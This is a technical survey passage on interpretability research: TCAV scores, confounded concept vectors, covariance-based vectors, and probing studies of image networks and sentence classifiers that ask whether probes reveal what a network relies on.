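Colour was less important than the digit but far more important than the random mark, and its effect mostly fell as its link with the digit weakened. The exact ratios are less reliable because the figures for colour come from direct editing, while the tests of the digit and the mark are meant to check the generator. An imperfect drawing of an 8 could explain part of the gap between 0.152 and 0.2.

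Passing both tests doesn't prove that the generator handles colour correctly. It could draw digits well and ignore the random mark, yet slightly change a digit's shape whenever it changed the colour. Goyal and colleagues say that failing a test would be informative, but that passing one does not establish that an estimate is correct.

They also trained smaller networks on the coloured digits. The largest network, a ResNet-100, tended to rely on colour more than a much shallower ResNet or a simple convolutional network did. So a confounder's effect can depend on the architecture, even when the data is the same.

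### Why TCAV scores are so high

In TCAV's defence, the two quantities that Goyal and colleagues compared are on different scales. The causal effect measures the size of a change, but a TCAV score reflects only its direction. The neutral TCAV score is 0.5, and a score of 0.76 does not mean 76% of the maximum importance. Kim and colleagues themselves point out that one could instead use a measure that includes the size.

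A TCAV score of 1.0 and an effect of 0.00 can both be correct. *E-TCAV* (2026) explains that TCAV uses the logit, the raw class score before it is converted to a probability. Suppose red raises the logit for "horizontal" from 8 to 9 in every picture of a horizontal bar. The derivative is always positive, so the TCAV score is 1.0, but the probability rises only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. On Goyal and colleagues' measure, this difference would round to 0.00.

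This defence makes TCAV less useful for comparing models. If a score of 1.0 can mean a negligible effect or a large one, the difference between two networks' scores does not show which relies on the concept more. In the bars example, the network trained at 90/10 did not use colour and scored 1.0, while the networks trained at 98/2 and 99/50 relied on it heavily and scored 0.96.

TCAV ranked first in Yang and Kim's comparison of object and scene classifiers partly because the test required only a difference in the right direction between two networks at opposite extremes. An error that raised both scores equally would have cancelled out. It also helped that Yang and Kim learned the concept vector for "dog" from pictures in which dogs were equally common in every scene, so the vector could pick up little information about the scene. They describe the same procedure for the networks trained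 with a dog in only some scenes, where a vector learned from the training pictures would have mixed information about the dog with information about bamboo.

### Confounders inside the concept vector

In the invented scene network, the vector for "dog" also represented bamboo when the two always appeared together. The correlation is weaker in the coloured bars example. In this example, one unit in the network is 1 for a horizontal bar and 0 for a vertical one, and another is 1 for red and 0 for green. The "horizontal" score equals the first unit, so colour doesn't affect it. For simplicity, the concept vector for "red" is the average activations of red bars minus those of green bars.

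| Pictures used for the vector | Vector (orientation, colour) | Derivative of the "horizontal" score |
|---|---|---|
| Red in 50% of both classes | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Red in 60% / 40% | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 |
| Red in 90% / 10% | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 |
| Horizontal bars only | (0, 1) | 0 |

At 60/40 the vector points slightly towards "horizontal". The derivative is small but positive for every picture, so the TCAV score is already 1. In a real network, noise in the vector would make the result less extreme.

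The significance test can't correct this error. *E-TCAV* learns 30 vectors per concept and tests whether their scores differ from 0.5. If every vector comes from similarly confounded pictures, all 30 have the same bias, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how much of an ordinary concept vector comes from such correlations. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, they trained a linear probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected pictures that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to separate those false positives from other pictures without the object. The second probe for "horse", for example, learned its vector from pictures that contained no horses.

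On new pictures, the ordinary probes identified the objects with 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes with 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

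The accuracy figures are good evidence that a probe can recognise a concept without having learned it. The similarity between the two vectors is harder to interpret. The procedure selects false positives that score highly on the first vector, so the second vector would partly resemble the first anyway. Some false positives may also share real features with the object. A cow has legs and a long face, and a probe that responds to these has learned something about horses, even though Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues would count it as a spurious correlation.

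Their other test avoids the first problem. They replaced the background of each test picture with a random picture that didn't contain the concept.

| Type of vector | Original background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference between averages | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Fitted to the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The ordinary probes lost most of their advantage over guessing. Some of this loss may be due to the strange appearance of the edited pictures, but the visualisations also suggest that the probes relied on the background. The "car" vector responded to roads and vegetation. The "building" vector often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. Dependence on position is one of three problems that *Explaining Explainability* (2024) identified in concept vectors, along with overlap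 between concepts and inconsistency across layers.

These vectors still contained some information about the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" in all 1,000 ImageNet classes and got about 70% for dog breeds and close to 50% for most other classes. But in several late layers, the scores were not clearly higher for dog breeds, so a user's conclusion about whether dogs mattered could depend on which layer they chose.

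### Covariance-based vectors

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tries to correct another weakness of linear probes. Training sets a probe's weights to separate two groups of pictures as well as possible, so it also gives weight to units that only help to cancel noise. These units are the suppressors from the watermark experiments, where the example had x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η. If x₁ and x₂ are two units in a network, with z as the concept and η as noise, the best probe has the weight vector (1, −1). Adding the concept to a picture changes only x₁, so the true direction is (1, 0). Suppose the network's output is −x₂. This output doesn't depend on the concept, so its derivative along the true direction is 0, but its derivative along the probe's vector is 1.

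Pahde and colleagues replaced the probe's weights with the covariance between the activations a and the concept label t, divided by the variance of the label:

v = cov(a, t) ÷ var(t).

For a concept that is either present or absent, this vector points in the same direction as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. In the example, the vector is (1, 0) because x₂ is not correlated with the concept.

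They tested the method on pictures to which they could add a known concept. The true direction was the difference between a picture's activations with and without the concept. In a VGG16 network, covariance-based vectors were closer to this direction than the probes' vectors at every convolutional layer and on all three datasets. The probes' vectors detected the concept more accurately, so accuracy was a misleading way to choose between the two.

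Another test used computer-generated birds whose class depended on a single body part, with all other parts chosen at random. The network had to use that part, so the TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three architectures with covariance-based vectors, but only in a ResNet-18 with the probes' vectors.

Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to make networks less sensitive to a timestamp that appeared only on some melanoma pictures. In a VGG16, the timestamp's share of the attribution fell from 62% to 26% with the covariance-based vector, and to between 54% and 60% with vectors from linear classifiers. The differences were much smaller in the other two architectures, where the covariance-based vector lowered the share from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%.

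Using the covariance removes noise unrelated to the concept, but not confounders. Anything that correlates with the concept in the example pictures becomes part of the vector. This is why, in Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiment, the difference between averages did no better than ordinary probes on random backgrounds. More data didn't help these vectors much. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, the one horse on a beach hardly changes the average, whereas a probe can adjust its boundary to classify that picture correctly.

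*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found this overlap in covariance-based vectors for faces, where "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions because both are common in pictures of men. The paper adds a penalty that pushes the vectors for different concepts towards right angles. The vectors became almost perpendicular and detected their concepts nearly as well as before. But two perpendicular vectors can both point in the wrong direction, and a network may really represent beards and moustaches in overlapping ways. The method also requires labels for the confounders, so it can't separate a concept from a confounder that nobody has thought of.

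### Sampling within one class

A simpler precaution is to learn the vector from pictures of a single class. In the bar example, horizontal bars alone gave the correct vector because the orientation was the same in every picture. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend the same for probes and covariance-based vectors. They warn that if the pictures come from different classes, a vector for the confounder will also contain the features that define the classes.

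Strong confounding leaves few suitable pictures. In Delzer and Bender's most strongly confounded datasets, 98% of one class lacked the confounder and 98% of the other had it. With 400 training pictures per class, only eight in each class were exceptions, so a within-class vector had to be based on 392 pictures of one kind and eight of the other. Anything those eight happened to share could end up in the vector.

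Delzer and Bender used the vectors to correct the networks. They inserted a layer that gave all pictures the same activation along the confounder's direction, then retrained the later layers. They averaged the accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of class and confounder, so that the rare combinations counted as much as the common ones.

This correction raised the average from 51.1% to 78.6% when the confounder was background brightness, so eight exceptions were enough for a useful vector. The average rose only from 72.7% to 74.4% when the task was to recognise blond hair and the confounder was gender. Delzer and Bender think eight pictures are too few to represent something as complex as gender. The correction also assumes that the confounder and the relevant features lie in perpendicular directions, and if they don't, that would also limit the gain.

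Covariance-based vectors usually worked better than vectors from probes. In one example, the network classified the growth stage of ovarian follicles, with size as a natural confounder. A probe's vector raised the average from 72.5% to 76.6%, and a covariance-based vector with otherwise identical settings would have raised it to 81.1%. This difference is weak evidence on its own because the test set was only about a tenth of 1,507 pictures. Delzer and Bender's selection procedure had chosen the probe's vector because it did better on the validation pictures. In most of their datasets, the validation set contained only two examples of each rare combination.

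If the confounder is present in every picture of one class and absent from every picture of the other, a within-class vector can't be computed. Generated pictures can then supply the missing combinations. Delzer and Bender tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses a diffusion model to change each picture just enough to reverse the network's prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the new picture joins the training set with its original label. The method had the highest average accuracy on six of nine datasets. For blond hair it reached 79.1%, compared with 74.4% for the concept vector, even though the diffusion model had learned from the same confounded pictures as the network. But the method had an advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data.

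## Networks trained to name the shape, the texture or the colour of the same pictures

Goyal and colleagues measured what a network relies on, whereas Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined what a network encodes. They labelled one pool of pictures by shape, by texture and by colour, and trained separate networks on each set of labels. Every concept was therefore the target for some networks and irrelevant to the others. They then trained probes for all three concepts on each network and on an untrained network with random weights.

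### The pictures and the probes

Their Trifeature dataset combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each picture shows one shape at a random position, tilted by up to 45 degrees. The dataset has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 pictures in total. It is still in use. *SynCo* (2026), for instance, pairs up Trifeature pictures to test models that combine two inputs.

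Hermann and Lampinen kept three values of each concept out of the training pictures. A network learning to name colours, for example, might never see a square, a triangle or a circle in training. It trained on 3,430 pictures and was tested on 3,570 others. Every test picture had an unfamiliar shape, an unfamiliar texture or both, so memorising particular combinations would not have helped. Seven values of each concept remained, so guessing gives an accuracy of 14.3%.

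The second dataset consists of Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large version of another. The psychologist David Navon introduced them in the 1970s to study how people process a whole picture and its details. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith adapted them for neural networks in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), treating the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. Shape and texture differ only in scale, which makes it fairer to compare them. The dataset has 3,250 pictures and 23 possible letters, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 4.3%.

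Hermann and Lampinen used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the older, simpler AlexNet. They trained linear classifiers as probes on three layers of AlexNet (the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it) and two stages of ResNet-50 (before and after the final averaging step). They tried 36 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on validation pictures. The concepts were uncorrelated in the pictures used for the probes, so a probe for colour could not succeed by detecting shape. This avoids the problem that confounders caused for concept activation vectors.

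### What training added and removed

In the untrained networks, colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and from ResNet-50. Shape was the next easiest to decode and texture the hardest in both architectures. With the Navon figures, probes identified both letters with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% from ResNet-50. Untrained networks allow this decoding because random filters still respond differently to, for example, red and blue, and a linear probe needs only a consistent difference.

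After training, the target became easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other two concepts became harder to decode but stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen call these changes enhancement and suppression. The next table shows them in AlexNet.

| Layer of AlexNet | Untrained network | Target after training | Other concepts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | Highest accuracy, perfect for colour | High | Mostly lower than untrained |
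| First fully connected | Lower | High | Lower than in the previous layer |
| Second fully connected | Lowest, still above chance | High | Lowest, still above chance |

Accuracy fell from layer to layer even in the untrained network, so a drop towards the output isn't by itself a sign that training has removed a concept. Training prevented the drop for the target but not for the other concepts.

The size of the suppression in AlexNet may be partly due to its narrow fully connected layers. Hermann and Lampinen made the unusual choice to shrink these layers in proportion to the number of classes, which left only 29 units per layer for Trifeature. A layer that small has little room for information the task doesn't require. They mention the effect of width as an open question. Narrow layers can't be the whole explanation, because suppression also occurred in ResNet-50, which doesn't have them.

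### The untrained network as a baseline

A probe that finds colour in a trained network may have found something that was there before training began, since a probe identifies colour perfectly even in an untrained AlexNet. Training can also remove information that a probe still detects. Suppose a probe identifies shapes with 40% accuracy in a network trained on colour, but with 70% accuracy in the same network before training. Training then removed information about shape, although comparing the 40% only with the 14.3% expected from guessing would suggest that the network had learned something about shape.

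This baseline can be constructed in more than one way. Hermann and Lampinen rescaled the pictures for the trained networks, using the average and spread of the training data, but gave the untrained networks the original pictures, so the two differed in more than training. Such details can matter. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) compared networks with brain scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and found that the answer to its title question depends on a normalisation convention.

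How well a random network scores also depends on the measure. In language models, *SAEBench* (2025) reports that linear probes usually do much worse on randomly initialised models than on trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a much smaller gap with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. But the random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few specific words or word fragments, and did not become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including a randomised model. Models randomised in a way that kept the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained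 model more than its actual starting point did, so researchers need to say which kind of random network they used.

### When two concepts predict the label

In further experiments, Hermann and Lampinen turned one of the irrelevant concepts into a confounder. They assigned each shape a colour, such as red for triangles, and varied the probability that a shape appeared in its assigned colour. At a probability of 0.5, half the triangles were red and the rest were other colours. The target still determined the label completely.

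In AlexNet, the confounder hardly became easier to decode as its correlation with the label increased. Its decodability stayed at or below the untrained level until the probability of the colour matching the shape reached 0.9, where it rose slightly above that level. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. A colour that matched the shape 80% of the time was therefore about as easy to decode from a shape network as a colour unrelated to the shape. Comparing probe accuracies would have revealed almost no sign of the confounder, as with Achara and colleagues' probes for gender.

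This doesn't establish that the networks ignored the confounder, because Hermann and Lampinen did not measure reliance in the picture experiments.

When two concepts matched in every picture, either one was enough to predict the label. When shape and colour always matched, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less well, and in two of the three layers less well than before training. When shape and texture always matched, shape was easier to decode, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, too, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. Training can therefore make a concept harder to decode even when that concept predicts the label perfectly.

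In each pair, the concept that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that probing an untrained network is a way to predict, with little computation, which concepts a trained one might use. The evidence for this is thin, as they tried only two pairs and never matched colour with texture. Shape was easier to decode than texture, even though a texture is recognisable from 10 by 10 pixels and a shape fills a square of 128 by 128. This doesn't fit the obvious alternative explanation that networks favour whatever is visible in the smallest patch.

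### An easy concept against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen did measure reliance in another experiment, which used no pictures. Each input was a list of 32 digits, each 0 or 1. A single linear layer could extract the easy concept from the first half of the list. The hard concept came from the second half and was an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two values is 1. No linear layer can compute it. The hard concept agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and the easy concept agreed in 50% to 100%, depending on the dataset. They trained a small five-layer network on 256 examples.

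To test whether the network used one concept, the researchers made the other uninformative and measured accuracy again. A network that ignored the first concept would score 50%.

When the easy concept was right 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. The next table shows why this is a poor strategy. The percentages follow from the two concepts' errors being independent.

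| Easy concept | Hard concept | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% |
| Wrong | Right | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% |

The concepts disagree in 26% of examples, and the hard one is right in 18 of every 26 such examples. The best strategy is therefore to always follow the hard concept, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the easy one. The network learned the hard concept from 256 examples when the easy one was uninformative, so lack of data doesn't explain its choice.

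The probes could reliably decode the hard concept only when the network used it, and more flexible probes with four times as many examples recovered little more. The easy concept was fairly decodable even when it had nothing to do with the label. Probes could also decode individual inputs from either half with about 80% accuracy when the concept they belonged to was irrelevant, so the network kept information about the hard concept's inputs even when it did not combine them. High probe accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a network uses a concept as simple as a colour or a single input, though it may be stronger evidence for concepts that take several steps to compute.

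The result also depended on how long the network had trained. When the easy concept predicted the correct label only 65% of the time, the network relied on it at first, then less as it learned the hard concept.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a concept predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They also addressed a weakness in the earlier test. When two concepts are correlated, even the best possible classifier may use both, so some reliance on the less predictive one is not a mistake. Their measure is

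shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier,

where reliance is how closely the decisions follow the more available concept, minus how closely they follow the more predictive one. Linear models had little bias. A single hidden layer was enough to produce one, and deeper networks had more. In one test, the pictures contained a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was much larger, even if its colour was the less reliable clue.

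However, a concept's availability may not be fixed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimated availability from a mathematical approximation of how a network learns, and found that it rose with the concept's correlation with the label. By that measure, a probe on an untrained network captures only part of a concept's availability.

### How similar the networks are to each other

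A probe examines one concept at a time. To compare whole layers, Hermann and Lampinen used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each network, they calculated how much the activations differed between every pair of pictures, then correlated these differences between two networks. A correlation of 1 means that pairs whose activations differ more in one network also differ more in the other, even if no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other.

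| Two networks from separate runs | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 |

Networks trained on different concepts were less similar to each other than to an untrained network. This could happen if, for example, training on shape moved a network one unit from its starting point and training on colour moved it one unit in a perpendicular direction. Each trained network would then be one unit from the start but about 1.4 units from the other. Enhancement and suppression would have this effect because each task strengthens a concept that the other weakens.

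The low figure for texture is a reason to doubt that these numbers measure what the networks compute. Hermann and Lampinen use two tiny networks that both compute XOR to illustrate the problem. In one, the two hidden units detect "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1". In the other, they detect "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1".

| Input | Hidden units, first network | Hidden units, second network |
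|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The distance between two inputs is measured here as the number of hidden units that differ. In the first network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) have identical hidden units, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are as far apart as possible. In the second network, the reverse is true. All other pairs are 1 apart in both networks. The correlation between the two sets of distances is therefore −1, even though the networks produce the same output for every input.

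Similarity can also be misleadingly high. A network trained to report both the easy and the hard concept looked very similar to one trained on the easy concept alone, so a researcher comparing the two could easily conclude that the first didn't compute the hard concept.

### How strongly a network encodes what it needs

To look for the cause, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to predict several independent concepts through separate outputs, usually until accuracy was close to 100% on all of them (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*). Every concept was a target, so confounding could not explain differences in how strongly a network encoded them. They measured this strength as the share of the variance in a layer's activations that a concept's value accounts for.

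*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a small network that learned one easy and one hard concept, the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the network's representations and the hard one about 5%. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard concept first. Part of the remaining gap arose because a hard concept, such as XOR, can be computed in various ways. Rare concepts also explained less variance than common ones. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, concepts that the model output earlier generally explained more.

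Moving the activations along the hard concept's direction still reversed the network's answer for that concept without changing the other answer, and it took a smaller push than for the easy concept. A method that looks for large variation would miss the hard concept, though. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy concept but no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better.

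The order of the concepts varied across the experiments with pictures. Plain convolutional networks encoded colour most strongly and ResNets encoded shape most strongly, although both had learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When each picture had three objects and each question had only two possible answers, the ResNets no longer encoded shape most strongly. Variance is therefore a poor way to rank concepts within one network. Comparing the same concept across two networks, as Yang and Kim did with the dog, removes some of these biases but perhaps not all. In the small network, the variance due to the easy concept kept growing while the network learned the hard one, long after accuracy on the easy concept had levelled off.

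### Shape and texture in networks trained on photographs

Networks trained on ordinary photographs can also encode a concept but make little use of it. Hermann and colleagues, who introduced the Navon pictures to this field, also tested ImageNet networks on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 chose the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%, so only 19.5% of the answers that matched either one followed the shape. Yet probes could extract more information about shape from the later layers than these answers reflected. The preference for texture came mainly from the training data, since the same architectures learned to name shapes at least as easily as textures when the labels required it.

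*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested whether these networks depend on texture, as many researchers had concluded from such results for several years. The tests weakened one concept at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed away the texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes, though part of that drop may be due to unfamiliarity, because finely shuffled pictures look very unnatural. The 80% result is hard to explain if the network needs texture. Removal tests can give a different result from pictures with conflicting shape and texture because they measure how well the network manages without one of the two, rather than which one it follows when both are present.

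### Larger datasets and newer architectures

The main evidence against suppression as a general rule comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. They generated 1.3 million pictures of objects from 117 categories, at random positions and angles and in front of random backgrounds. They trained ResNets on these pictures to estimate the object's distance, position or rotation, or to name its category. In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets were often at least as similar to each other as networks with the same target but different random starting weights. The networks with different targets diverged only in the last few layers. Networks trained on distance, position or rotation usually encoded the category much better than untrained networks did, although they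 weren't trained to name it.

To find out why, Xie and colleagues trained further networks on pictures from a single category. These encoded category less well in the middle layers than networks that had seen all 117 categories, so variety in a concept seems to help a network encode it even when the task doesn't require it. In one exception, which resembles the Trifeature result, networks trained to name categories encoded position worse in the last two layers if position had varied in training, though they encoded it better in the middle layers.

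The disagreement with Hermann and Lampinen is thus smaller than it appears. They probed only upper layers, where Xie and colleagues also found that the networks diverged. Their concepts were also simple enough for random filters to pick up, so training could add little. An object's category is much harder to read from random filters, so almost any training on varied pictures is likely to improve on the untrained network. Some of Xie and colleagues' targets are also related to each other. The angle of a chair, for example, is defined relative to its usual upright position, so estimating it requires some knowledge of what a chair looks like.

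Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models, 51 of them transformers. They described each model by 50 dimensions of similarity among 22,248 photographs of objects, and scored each dimension from 0 to 1 by how consistently it recurred in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, and untrained networks scored close to zero. Trained models therefore share structure that untrained ones lack, contrary to what the Trifeature comparison would suggest. But the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its overall similarity structure as the shared ones. Two networks could share several important dimensions and still get a low score from a method that compares their overall similarity structure.

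Recent work on vision transformers also finds that a concept can be easy to decode without having much influence in the network. *IRIS* (2026) found layers in which the orientation of a striped pattern was still linearly decodable but no longer determined which patterns had similar representations. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on natural images to separate objects from their backgrounds. These probes relied much less on convexity, symmetry and parallel edges than one would expect given how well other probes could decode those properties.

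Further training can suppress a concept in these models too, but it doesn't always. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) compared image encoders before and after they were integrated into models that handle both pictures and text. It used greyscale pictures, so a probe for an object's typical colour had to rely on what the encoder had learned about the object. Information about objects became harder to decode in two models built on the encoder CLIP, but remained largely intact in PaliGemma, which uses a different encoder. The useful baseline here is the encoder before the further training, because comparison with a random network would not show what that training had changed.

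## Sentence classifiers probed for grammar they do not need

The image networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained to name shapes still encoded colour. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether sentence classifiers also encode concepts they don't need. In the classifiers' training data, a grammatical concept such as verb tense always had the same value, so it could not help predict the label. Probes still detected the concept almost as well as in classifiers trained on data in which it varied.

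### The inference task and the control datasets

The task is natural language inference. A network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is "The two women walked home", then "The women moved" follows, "The women never left the office" contradicts it, and "The women were tired" is neutral.

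The sentences come from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. For the tense experiment, Ravichander and colleagues made what they call a control dataset by keeping only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made two more, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular direct objects (43,178 pairs).

A network trained on fewer sentences may encode less information of every kind, so for comparison they trained other networks on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size, in which tense and number varied.

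The concepts were probably not perfectly constant in the control datasets. A parser supplied the grammatical labels, which matched those of the probing benchmark in only 88% to 89% of cases. The selection also covered only main clauses, so a past-tense sentence could still contain a present-tense verb elsewhere.

The four networks are of a type common before transformers. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, adds up the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) of all the words in a sentence and ignores their order. The other three are BiLSTMs, which read the sentence word by word in both directions and produce a single vector for it by taking the average, the maximum or the last of their internal states. All four started with pretrained GloVe embeddings and adjusted them during training.

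The probe, a small network with 200 hidden units, took the frozen sentence vectors as input and predicted, for example, whether the main verb was past or present. The answer depended on different words in the training and test sentences, so memorising the tense of particular verbs would not have helped.

The table gives the probes' accuracy, first for the networks trained on varied sentences and then for those trained with the concept held constant. Chance accuracy is 50%.

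| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 82.4% / 82.2% | 76.6% / 75.7% | 75.5% / 74.4% |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9% / 82.8% | 79.5% / 78.8% | 76.1% / 75.5% |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.1% / 81.0% | 78.6% / 79.5% | 74.8% / 72.4% |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4% / 78.4% | 81.5% / 78.9% | 72.7% / 72.8% |

Probe accuracy was lower with the concept held constant in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but only by 0.8 points on average. This may be a real effect, but it is far too small for anyone to tell from a probe accuracy of 82% which kind of data a network was trained on.

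### Where the grammar came from

Most of the information about tense was in the GloVe embeddings before the networks learned anything about inference. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, the probes' accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between varied and constant tense. Accuracy was 67% to 71% for the number of the subject and 62% to 65% for the number of the object.

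Training on inference may even have removed some of this information. With GloVe embeddings, the probe for tense reached 80.4% accuracy on the last-state BiLSTM trained on 69,652 varied pairs, but 74.6% on the same design trained on all of MultiNLI. Accuracy was also lower with the full training set for the other two BiLSTMs and for both kinds of grammatical number, though not consistently for the bag-of-words model. This looks like the suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found in image networks.

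It is less clear why the probes still did better than chance with random embeddings. The networks may have learned something about tense, or the probes may have relied on words that tend to accompany one tense, such as "yesterday". The experiment did not include a network with random weights throughout, which would have been a useful baseline.

### The letter task

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial inference task. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long. The hypothesis follows from the premise if both begin with the same letter, so "ab" follows from "a" but "ba" does not. They inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter of some strings and trained a probe to detect it. In the probe's own data, a random half of the strings contained c.

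The table gives the results for a BiLSTM with 200 hidden units, which solved the inference task perfectly in all four conditions.

| Condition | Strings that contain c | Can c help with the task? | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | No | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with a | Yes, in place of the premise's first letter | 93.6% |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with a | Yes, in place of both first letters | 91.1% |
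| Full | Both strings whenever the hypothesis follows | Yes, on its own | 100% |

The name "uncorrelated" is misleading because the letter c, though unrelated to the label in that condition, indicates how the premise begins, and the network could compare that with the start of the hypothesis. The partial condition is hard to interpret because an appendix table implies that 99.8% of its strings had the same value for c, while the description implies about half. The noise condition is therefore the best test of whether a network encodes useless information, and the probe was right nine times out of ten in that condition.

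Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason. Networks with 10 to 600 hidden units performed equally well on the inference task, but c was harder to detect in the smaller ones. A larger probe did not necessarily detect c better.

Training a network to remove the letter did not work either. Ravichander and colleagues added a second classifier to detect c, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. In the noise condition the classifier ended up no better than chance, but a new probe trained afterwards was right at least 94% of the time, so the network still encoded the letter.

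### How far the argument goes

These experiments show that a probe can find a concept in a network whose task did not require it. They are weaker evidence about confounders, because a concept that never varies in training cannot cause errors there. If every verb is in the past tense, merging the representations of "walks" and "walked" would not reduce the training loss, and training may hardly change the embedding of "walks". A confounder that varies could cause errors on some examples, so suppressing it could reduce the loss.

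The noise condition partly addresses this objection, since c did vary and was still easy to detect. But c is only a single symbol, and even a random network might preserve it. The result may not extend to concepts that take several steps to compute.

The experiment also didn't establish that the comparison networks used tense. Their training data included several tenses, but whether one sentence follows from another may seldom depend on tense. On test pairs with the concept held constant, the control networks were more accurate than the comparison networks in 11 of 12 cases, so they lost nothing by never seeing it vary. If neither network relied on tense, equal probe accuracies were the right result, and the experiment can't show that probes miss a real difference in reliance. Measuring how much of the activations' variance tense explains wouldn't settle whether the networks used it.

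*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared two groups of networks, one of which certainly needed the concept. The inputs were strings of nested brackets of two types. One group learned to identify the type of the innermost open bracket, and the other learned to count the open brackets. After "([]", for example, the answers are "round" and "one". Counting does not require the type, since every opening bracket adds one and every closing bracket subtracts one.

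Jiang probed both groups for the type of the open bracket, using test strings matched so that neither the letter counts nor the last four symbols predicted it.

| Trained to predict | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Type of the innermost open bracket | 96% | 80% |
| Exact number of open brackets | 54% | 50% |
| Number of open brackets, in two categories | 56% | 55% |

These figures are from the third of four layers, before the networks produce their answer. Guessing gives 50%. A more flexible probe recovered nothing more from the counting networks. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, updates a running summary as it processes its input.

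For brackets, the probe did distinguish a target from an unneeded concept, probably because the network has to work out which bracket is still open, whereas a verb's tense was largely available from its embedding. The hard concept in Hermann and Lampinen's artificial data behaved the same way. But in a larger pretrained model, the gap for brackets disappeared when Jiang compared networks at equal accuracy on their own tasks.

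### Erasing a concept from the activations

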